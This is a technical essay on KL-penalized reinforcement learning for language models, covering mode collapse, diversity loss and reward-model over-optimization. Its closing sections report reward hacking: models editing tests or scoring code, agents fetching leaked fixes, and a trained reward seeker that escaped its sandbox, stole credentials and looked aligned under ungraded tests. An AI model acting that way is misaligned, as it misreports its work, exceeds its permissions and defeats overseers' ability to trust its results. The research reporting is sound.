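*Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) uses the standard example of fitting a single Gaussian to an equal mixture of two. Suppose the two components are centred at −3 and 3, each with variance 1. Minimizing the forward KL divergence gives a Gaussian centred at 0 with variance 10. It covers both components but peaks midway between them, where the target's density is about 2% of its maximum. The reverse KL divergence has two local minima, and in each the Gaussian covers one component and misses the other. People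 therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

Lambert applies this picture to language models, with supervised fine-tuning minimizing forward KL and reinforcement learning minimizing reverse KL, and concludes that reinforcement learning forgets less. If the policy already has one bump for old knowledge and another for the new task, reverse KL can shift the new bump towards the target without disturbing the old one, while forward KL pulls probability away from the old one. A toy model with only one bump might suggest the opposite, because reinforcement learning can settle on one bump of the target and abandon the rest.

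The standard illustration also depends on the Gaussian being unable to match the target. Both divergences are zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with a distribution that could take any shape, and minimizing either divergence recovered both bumps.

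A three-action example in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) shows the same dependence without Gaussians. The target is (0.05, 0.70, 0.25), and the policy must be either (0.75, 0.15, 0.10) or (0.20, 0.05, 0.75). Forward KL is lower for the first policy (1.17 against 1.50), while reverse KL is lower for the second (0.97 against 1.71). If the policy could be any distribution over the three actions, minimizing either divergence would give the target.

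### The policy that a KL penalty aims for

Earlier examples stated the best policy under a KL penalty without deriving it. For a single prompt, this target policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log π*(y) − β log π_ref(y) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy:

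$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy being trained, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the reverse KL divergence to π*, which reaches its minimum of zero when π = π*.

This target can have two peaks even with reverse KL. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example in which a suitable reward makes the optimal policy exactly a mixture of two Gaussians.

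Dividing the target's probabilities for two outputs removes Z and leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01 and earn a reward of 1, while everything else earns 0. Their ratio stays at 9 to 1 for every β:

| Penalty β | First correct answer | Second correct answer | Wrong answers |
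|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.9% | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.2 | 84.9% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 89.96% | 10.00% | 0.04% |

A weaker KL penalty makes wrong answers less likely but doesn't make the rarer correct answer more likely relative to the more common one. The effect of a given penalty strength β also depends on the reference model. For the best policy to be correct 90% of the time, β has to be about 0.23 if the reference model is correct 10% of the time, and about 0.46 if it is correct half the time.

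Small differences in reward have a much larger effect. If two answers score 1.0 and 0.9 and β is 0.01, the exponential factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The lower-scoring answer would have to start out about 22,000 times as likely as the other for the two to end up equally likely.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) cites the same formula as proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because no output's probability falls to zero. That is true but gives little practical protection. If the two answers start out equally likely, the worse one has about a 1% chance of appearing even once in 256 attempts.

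### A target that is already narrow

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that training can reduce diversity by optimizing its objective correctly. If the KL penalty is weak, small differences in reward concentrate the target distribution on the highest-scoring answers. The target also keeps any imbalance the reference model had between answers with equal rewards.

Using forward KL as the penalty does not necessarily preserve diversity. The best policy is then proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a number above the maximum reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Answers with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that this policy also concentrates on one strategy once the reward gap is large enough relative to β. Suppose one answer scores 1.0 and has a reference probability of 1%, and all the others score 0.9.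 With β at 0.01, that answer gets 90% of the probability under forward KL and 99.6% under reverse KL, so neither policy is diverse.

GX-Chen and colleagues also point out that training with a forward-KL penalty does not minimize a forward KL divergence to any fixed target, so the picture of the broad Gaussian does not apply. In their 2026 conference paper, they add that the choice of penalty still matters because it determines both the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimizes.

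Their proposed fix changes the rewards and keeps the usual penalty. Every answer above a quality threshold receives

$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\big(\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big)$$

where z is the good answer with the highest reference probability. In the example with probabilities of 0.09 and 0.01, a β of 0.1 raises the rarer answer's reward from 1 to 1.22, which makes the two answers equally likely under π*. They call this Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, or MARA.

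The first test of MARA used Qwen2.5-3B and rewarded the model equally for answering 1 or 2. Under ordinary training, all but one run ended with a single answer. Under MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often. MARA used the same range of penalties, so its success suggests that the target matters. But the target does not explain every collapse. Most ordinary runs settled on 1, which the original model preferred, but some must have settled on 2. Those runs did not reach the best policy, which would have kept the original preference for 1 because the rewards were equal.

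The results on more realistic tasks were less clear. For Qwen3-1.7B trained on chat prompts, the version of MARA with a reverse-KL penalty scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO. It gave slightly more distinct kinds of answer (4.14 against 3.96), but its semantic diversity was slightly lower (0.186 against 0.193), and both were below the original model's 0.220. The forward-KL version scored higher (1.60) and gave more distinct kinds of answer (4.62). For models that design drug molecules, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the existing method, although some of these differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

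### When the policy does not reach the target

Several papers from 2026 still blame reverse KL. *TMPO* (2026) argues that a policy can collapse to one mode "without penalty" because an output to which the policy gives zero probability adds nothing to the reverse divergence. But that probability has to go to other outputs. If the target divides its probability equally between two outputs, a policy that puts all its probability on one has a reverse KL of ln 2, or about 0.69, whereas a policy that matches the target has a reverse KL of zero. *SAGE* (2026) blames reverse KL for suppressing answers that the reference model rarely gives, but forward KL also preserves the reference model's imbalance among equally rewarded answers.

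A stronger case against reverse KL comes from policies that cannot represent the target. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with 27 possible outputs, the three-token sequences made from 0, 1 and 2. A sequence is correct if its last token matches its first, which is true of nine sequences. As β falls, the ideal target approaches the original model restricted to those nine. But the policy in this example chooses the last token based only on the middle one, not the first.

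Training put 97% of the probability on the sequences 000, 111 and 222 when β was 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone when β was 0.1. A policy fitted to the ideal target with forward KL spread its outputs more widely, but only about 39% of them were correct, compared with 35% for the original model. For a policy limited in this way, avoiding collapse meant losing most of the gain in accuracy.

The handicap explains only part of the collapse. A policy of this kind can be correct every time and still use three sequences. If all 27 sequences were equally likely at first, keeping three gives a KL divergence of ln 9, or about 2.2, and keeping only one gives ln 27, or about 3.3. With β at 0.1, the objective is therefore about 0.78 for the three-sequence policy and 0.67 for the single sequence, so training that ended on one sequence did not find the best policy. Dymetman found a similar failure after removing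 the handicap. Exact gradient ascent still collapsed when β was small, but starting from a solution for a moderate β substantially reduced the problem.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether the policy can represent π* and whether training reaches it. If both are true, as GX-Chen and colleagues assume, the final policy is π* and the mode-seeking tendency of reverse KL does not affect it. If the policy cannot represent π*, the direction of the divergence determines which approximation is best. If the policy can represent π* but training stops before reaching it, the result depends on the path training took. A language model can use all the earlier tokens, so it does not have the particular limitation Dymetman considers. Dymetman cites proofs that some simple correctness rules produce targets that no standard language model can match, but the proofs do not show how often this happens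 in training on mathematics or human preferences.

Some evidence suggests that the path matters. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* trained a one-layer transformer to find routes through a network of 100 points. Without a KL penalty, the variety of its routes kept falling even after it answered every training problem correctly. The exact reward gradient is zero at that stage, so the continued decline presumably came from random sampling. A KL penalty preserved variety but somewhat lowered the model's accuracy.

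Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute mode collapse to maximizing average reward, using the same rich-get-richer equation as the three-action model. The derivation of π* shows that a penalty gives equally rewarded answers a stable ratio, so their claim that collapse is inevitable even with entropy regularization or a KL penalty is too strong. They propose dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, which leads to probabilities proportional to reward. On a small grid with four equally good regions, GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while their method covered all four. A drawback of their method is that if one answer scores 1 and 100 others score 0.1 each, the best answer gets only 9% of the probability.

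Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, call reverse KL the root cause and propose DMPO, a method that approximates forward KL within each group of sampled answers. Their derivation also supports GX-Chen and colleagues' explanation, because it treats GRPO's target as concentrated entirely on the highest reward. On a set of hard optimization problems presented as images, a 7-billion-parameter model achieved 43.1% of the quality of reference solutions when trained with DMPO and 38.4% with GRPO. Training with DMPO's distribution-matching term alone gave 38.5%. The improvement therefore came from combining the two terms, so it is only weak evidence that reverse KL alone caused the problem.

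Forward KL has no consistent advantage in direct comparisons of penalties either. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a penalty comparing the policies only on correct answers, which in effect lets the policy abandon wrong answers without penalty, kept correctness high and preserved more of the original variety. Entropy bonuses and the usual KL penalties either reduced correctness or changed the mix of correct answers more.

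### Entropy and the price of reward

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, describe the loss of diversity with an empirical law:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here R is performance, H is the policy's entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to a training run. As entropy falls to zero, performance approaches a ceiling of b − a. For example, if a is 0.1 and b is 0.7, the ceiling is 0.60, and performance rises from 0.43 at an entropy of 1 to 0.58 at an entropy of 0.2.

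They explain the fall in entropy through a covariance, which we can derive for a softmax with one logit per action. If training changes each logit θ_i at the rate θ̇_i, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{dt} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{i\sim p}\big(\log p_i,\ \dot\theta_i\big)$$

Entropy falls when training mainly raises the logits of actions that are already likely. In the earlier example with probabilities (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and rewards (1, 1, 0), the most likely action fails, so the covariance is negative at first and one step raises the entropy from 0.90 to 0.96. Once failures are rare, the more likely of the two successful actions gains the most and entropy falls.

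Unlike the covariance formula, the exponential law does not follow from the softmax. In the three-action model, for example, the three update rules reached the same reward with different final entropies. A curve fitted to one training method may predict later stages of a run with that method, but its ceiling need not apply to other methods.

Li and colleagues' experiments support this caution. They tested Clip-Cov, Cui and colleagues' method of preserving entropy by limiting updates on high-covariance tokens. On six mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.3% with Clip-Cov, 42.5% with GRPO and 44.5% with DMPO. On text versions of the optimization problems, solution quality was 41.3%, 40.1% and 43.9%, respectively. Preserving entropy therefore helped slightly on the optimization problems but not on the mathematics benchmarks. DMPO also produced better results than GRPO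 despite having lower entropy during training.

Entropy per token can also miss differences between whole solutions. Suppose a model chooses equally among ten methods with its first token, then carries out the chosen method deterministically over 400 tokens. Its average entropy is only about 0.006 nats per token.

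## Over-optimizing a proxy reward

A policy that reaches the target π* scores well on the reward model, but the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Lambert describes over-optimization as the case where pursuing the proxy improves the true objective at first and then harms it. This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but not on new ones. An over-optimized policy scores well on new prompts too, but the score no longer tracks quality. The simplest toy model of a flawed reward does not predict this harm, so something it leaves out must explain it.

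### True value plus independent error

Suppose each output has a true value V and the reward model adds an independent error X, so that the proxy score is U = V + X. If V and X are normally distributed with mean zero, outputs that score u have an average true value of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = u\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, on average only half of a score's excess over the mean is real, so an output that scores 4 points above the mean is worth about 2 points above it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this effect regressional Goodhart, a term from an earlier taxonomy.

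In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n outputs and the developer keeps the one that scores highest. If V and X both have a variance of 1, the highest-scoring of 1,000 outputs has an average score of 4.6 and an average true value of 2.3. Choosing by true value instead would raise the average true value to 3.2.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β behaves similarly. For normal distributions, the factor e^(U/β) in the target policy π* only shifts the averages. The average score becomes 2/β, the average true value 1/β and the KL divergence 1/β². If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average score is 2d and the average true value is d. Weakening the penalty therefore always improves the outputs on average, but their true value rises only half as much as their score.

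### Errors with heavy tails

The result changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true value, outputs selected for extreme scores are on average no better than unselected ones, because an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. For example, if V has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the chance of an error above x falls as 1/x³, outputs that score above a large threshold t have an average true value of about 3/t, which is 0.3 at a threshold of 10 and 0.03 at 100. Milder selection does help, so the average true value rises and then falls as the threshold goes up.

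A KL penalty does not prevent this. Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x above 1. A policy could produce outputs with errors above 1,000 one time in a hundred, rather than one time in a billion, and otherwise copy the reference policy. This raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of only 0.15. Producing outputs with errors above a million one time in 100,000 raises the score by the same amount at a divergence of 0.0003. If the error were normal with a variance of 1, raising its average by 15 would take a divergence of at least 112.5.

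Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for policies that write one token at a time. Whenever the reward has heavy tails under the reference policy, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference policy. They do not prove that training finds such a policy, and they note that none exists if the reward function is bounded.

They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails, using a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to interpret. A search for high-scoring strings found one so improbable that outputting it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence, while raising the average score by less than 0.03. These results suggest light tails, although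 the search covered a tiny fraction of possible strings and the tests measured scores rather than the errors in those scores.

Light-tailed error is enough only if it is also independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value V is normal with a variance of 1 and the reward model is exact, except that it adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 when V is between −1 and 1. Raising the selection threshold from 1 to 3 lowers the average true value of the selected outputs from 0.74 to 0.34, because most high scores now come from mediocre outputs with large positive errors. At still higher thresholds the average slowly rises towards 1, but selection can never push it much higher than that, even though the errors average zero at every level of quality. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1 because the mediocre outputs with V closest to 1 need the smallest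 errors to pass the threshold.)

### The gold-reward experiments

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements of over-optimization in language models. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its score under the gold model.

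The gold score rose and then fell. With d again the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α and β are constants fitted separately for each method, and β is not the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance at which it peaks, and the reinforcement learning curve at about 2.7 times. Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, but the best-of-n formula, which they settled on using data up to n = 1,000, then held up to n = 60,000.

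The Gaussian toy corresponds to setting the second constant to zero. Gao and colleagues say that the gold score could never fall if independent normal error were the only problem. They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on, where its scores are less reliable. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that error and true value are dependent, though they say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails.

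Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold scores of policies trained against them fell more slowly. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller policy, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.

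### Is a gold reward model another toy?

In these experiments one network is trained to imitate another, and both have the GPT-3 architecture. This is much closer to RLHF than a toy model made of two random numbers, because the proxy's errors come from real training on real text. But the gold model replaces the people, who are the hardest part of RLHF to model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that errors may be correlated between reward models.

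An error shared by the proxy and the gold score would make optimization look safer than it is. Suppose the gold score is human value plus a bias, such as extra credit for long answers, and the proxy is the gold score plus a further error. If human value, the bias and the further error are independent and normal with the same variance, then on average two thirds of any excess proxy score shows up in the gold score, but only one third is human value.

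Evidence from human labels supports the same conclusion as the gold experiments. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a language model against one of the reward models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains in that reward model's score no longer came with gains in the other's. This test still misses biases that the labellers share. Users found one such bias in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic.

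### Direct preference methods and more data

Some methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them, including direct preference optimization (DPO), on summarization with Pythia models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. The judge was again a model, GPT-4. As the policy was allowed to move further from its starting point, the win rate rose and then fell, often within the first quarter of a pass through the data. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the methods.

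Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, did about as well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but aren't enough to distinguish between these two formulas.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a toy example that contains no random error. It has three possible responses, and the data contain one vote for each of the first two over the other. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio of those two responses' probabilities. A policy that nearly always gives the third response, which nobody has judged, can therefore have the same loss as one that splits its probability equally between the first two.

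A reward model can also be badly wrong about such responses while being accurate on average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* gives the example of harmful answers in a style so rare that the training data hardly include it. If one answer in a million has that style and the reward model overrates it by 100, the average error rises by only 0.0001. This is a worst-case analysis, and the paper leaves open how many failures in practice have this cause.

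How much more data helps was unclear until recently, because Gao and colleagues found no clean law for it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a toy in which every response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward. The average gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit set by the data by only about 10%.

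They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score was roughly a constant plus a multiple of the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the square root explained 99.2% of the variation and log M itself explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain there. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. A model of random draws therefore predicted how the peak grows with data, although its formula levels off where real gold scores can fall. The tests used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled outputs. Nobody has checked the law on human preferences or with policies trained by reinforcement learning.

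### What large training runs have shown

Reinforcement learning now often rewards a model for passing automatic tests, as well as for scoring well with a reward model. Hacks like the one in the three-action model, which researchers call reward hacking, also occur in practice. In 2025, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that models were changing tests or scoring code to raise their scores. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that a model in one of METR's experiments hacked in 80% of attempts, and in 95% when METR asked it to use only methods the designer likely intended.

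Several developers have described exploits that appeared during training. In *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), coding agents searched a project's version history for the correct fix or downloaded the finished source code. In the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the model's developers blocked known routes to leaked fixes, but agents found new ones later in training, such as reconnecting a local copy of a project to GitHub. After improving the block, the developers found no more hacking when they inspected the agents' work by hand.

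A model can learn such exploits instead of real ability. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Qwen3-8B trained in an environment that allowed hacking hacked 75% of the time and solved 14% of a set of LeetCode programming problems. When the training method reduced the reward for hacking, the model hacked 16% of the time and solved 24.5% of the problems.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that Qwen models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the researchers prompted them to look for hacks. The three-action model would explain this, because the probability of a hack hardly grows when the policy almost never samples it. Hacking also does not consistently increase with ability. Rogero cites comparisons in which more capable models hacked more, with exceptions for one developer's models, and another comparison in which more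 capable models hacked less.

Other failures have been gradual. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76% of the datasets it audited, that reward scored answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 67% of the goblin mentions.

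### Smooth curves from sudden exploits

The goblin case fits the first toy well. Playfulness was the intended quality, creature words were an error that raised the score, and training selected for both. Exploits can produce the same smooth hump when averaged over many outputs, even though in any single output an agent either downloads the answer or doesn't.

To see this, add one feature to the Gaussian toy. One output in 10,000 is an exploit that gets a huge score and is worth 0, the same as an average output. Best-of-n sampling then gives:

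| Outputs sampled | KL divergence | Chance of choosing an exploit | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 10.5 | almost 100% | 0.00 |

A hump in the average is therefore weak evidence about what individual outputs are like. At 100 outputs, true value is only 1% below what it would be without exploits, so a curve fitted up to that point would not predict the collapse. Gao and colleagues' successful extrapolation shows that their proxies had no such collapse over the range they tested, but a coding environment with an undiscovered loophole could have one.

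On one reading, then, the toy model captured the essential point that selecting harder on an imperfect measure finds more of its errors, whether they are small biases or loopholes in a test. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) similarly concludes from experience with coding agents that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy becomes more capable.

The other reading is that the toy drew attention to the wrong quantity. Researchers plotted quality against KL divergence from the initial policy and looked for a safe distance, but that distance doesn't distinguish hacking from honest success. If a policy hacks in one attempt in 1,000, making it hack every time requires a divergence of at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The minimum is the same for making it always produce an honest solution that starts with the same probability. Hacking depends on which exploits exist and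 how often the policy tries them, and KL divergence measures neither.

In the toy setting, an error in the proxy reward is a fixed number attached to an output, and selection finds it by chance. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A model that does this can look for errors deliberately. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their scaling laws might break down once models could manipulate the proxy.

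The toy also has no variable for behaviour outside the training tasks. Rewards for the Nerdy personality applied only when a prompt asked for that personality, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without such a prompt. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on number puzzles that could be hacked raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate of hacking on HumanEval, a separate coding benchmark, from 3% to 38%.

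In the most serious case, from Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew could be hacked. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The starting checkpoint never made unauthorized attacks, but this comparison does not separate the effect of hacking from that of further reinforcement learning. The researchers call their conclusion about real incidents tentative.

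These results suggest that the second reading is the better guide to what developers should measure. The toy proxy model gives good reason to expect hacking, but predicting when it will start requires the exploit's starting probability, as in the three-action model, and predicting how it will spread requires some account of shared parameters. Even a direct measure of quality might miss the result, since Anthropic's model appeared aligned when a test had no clear grader to satisfy.
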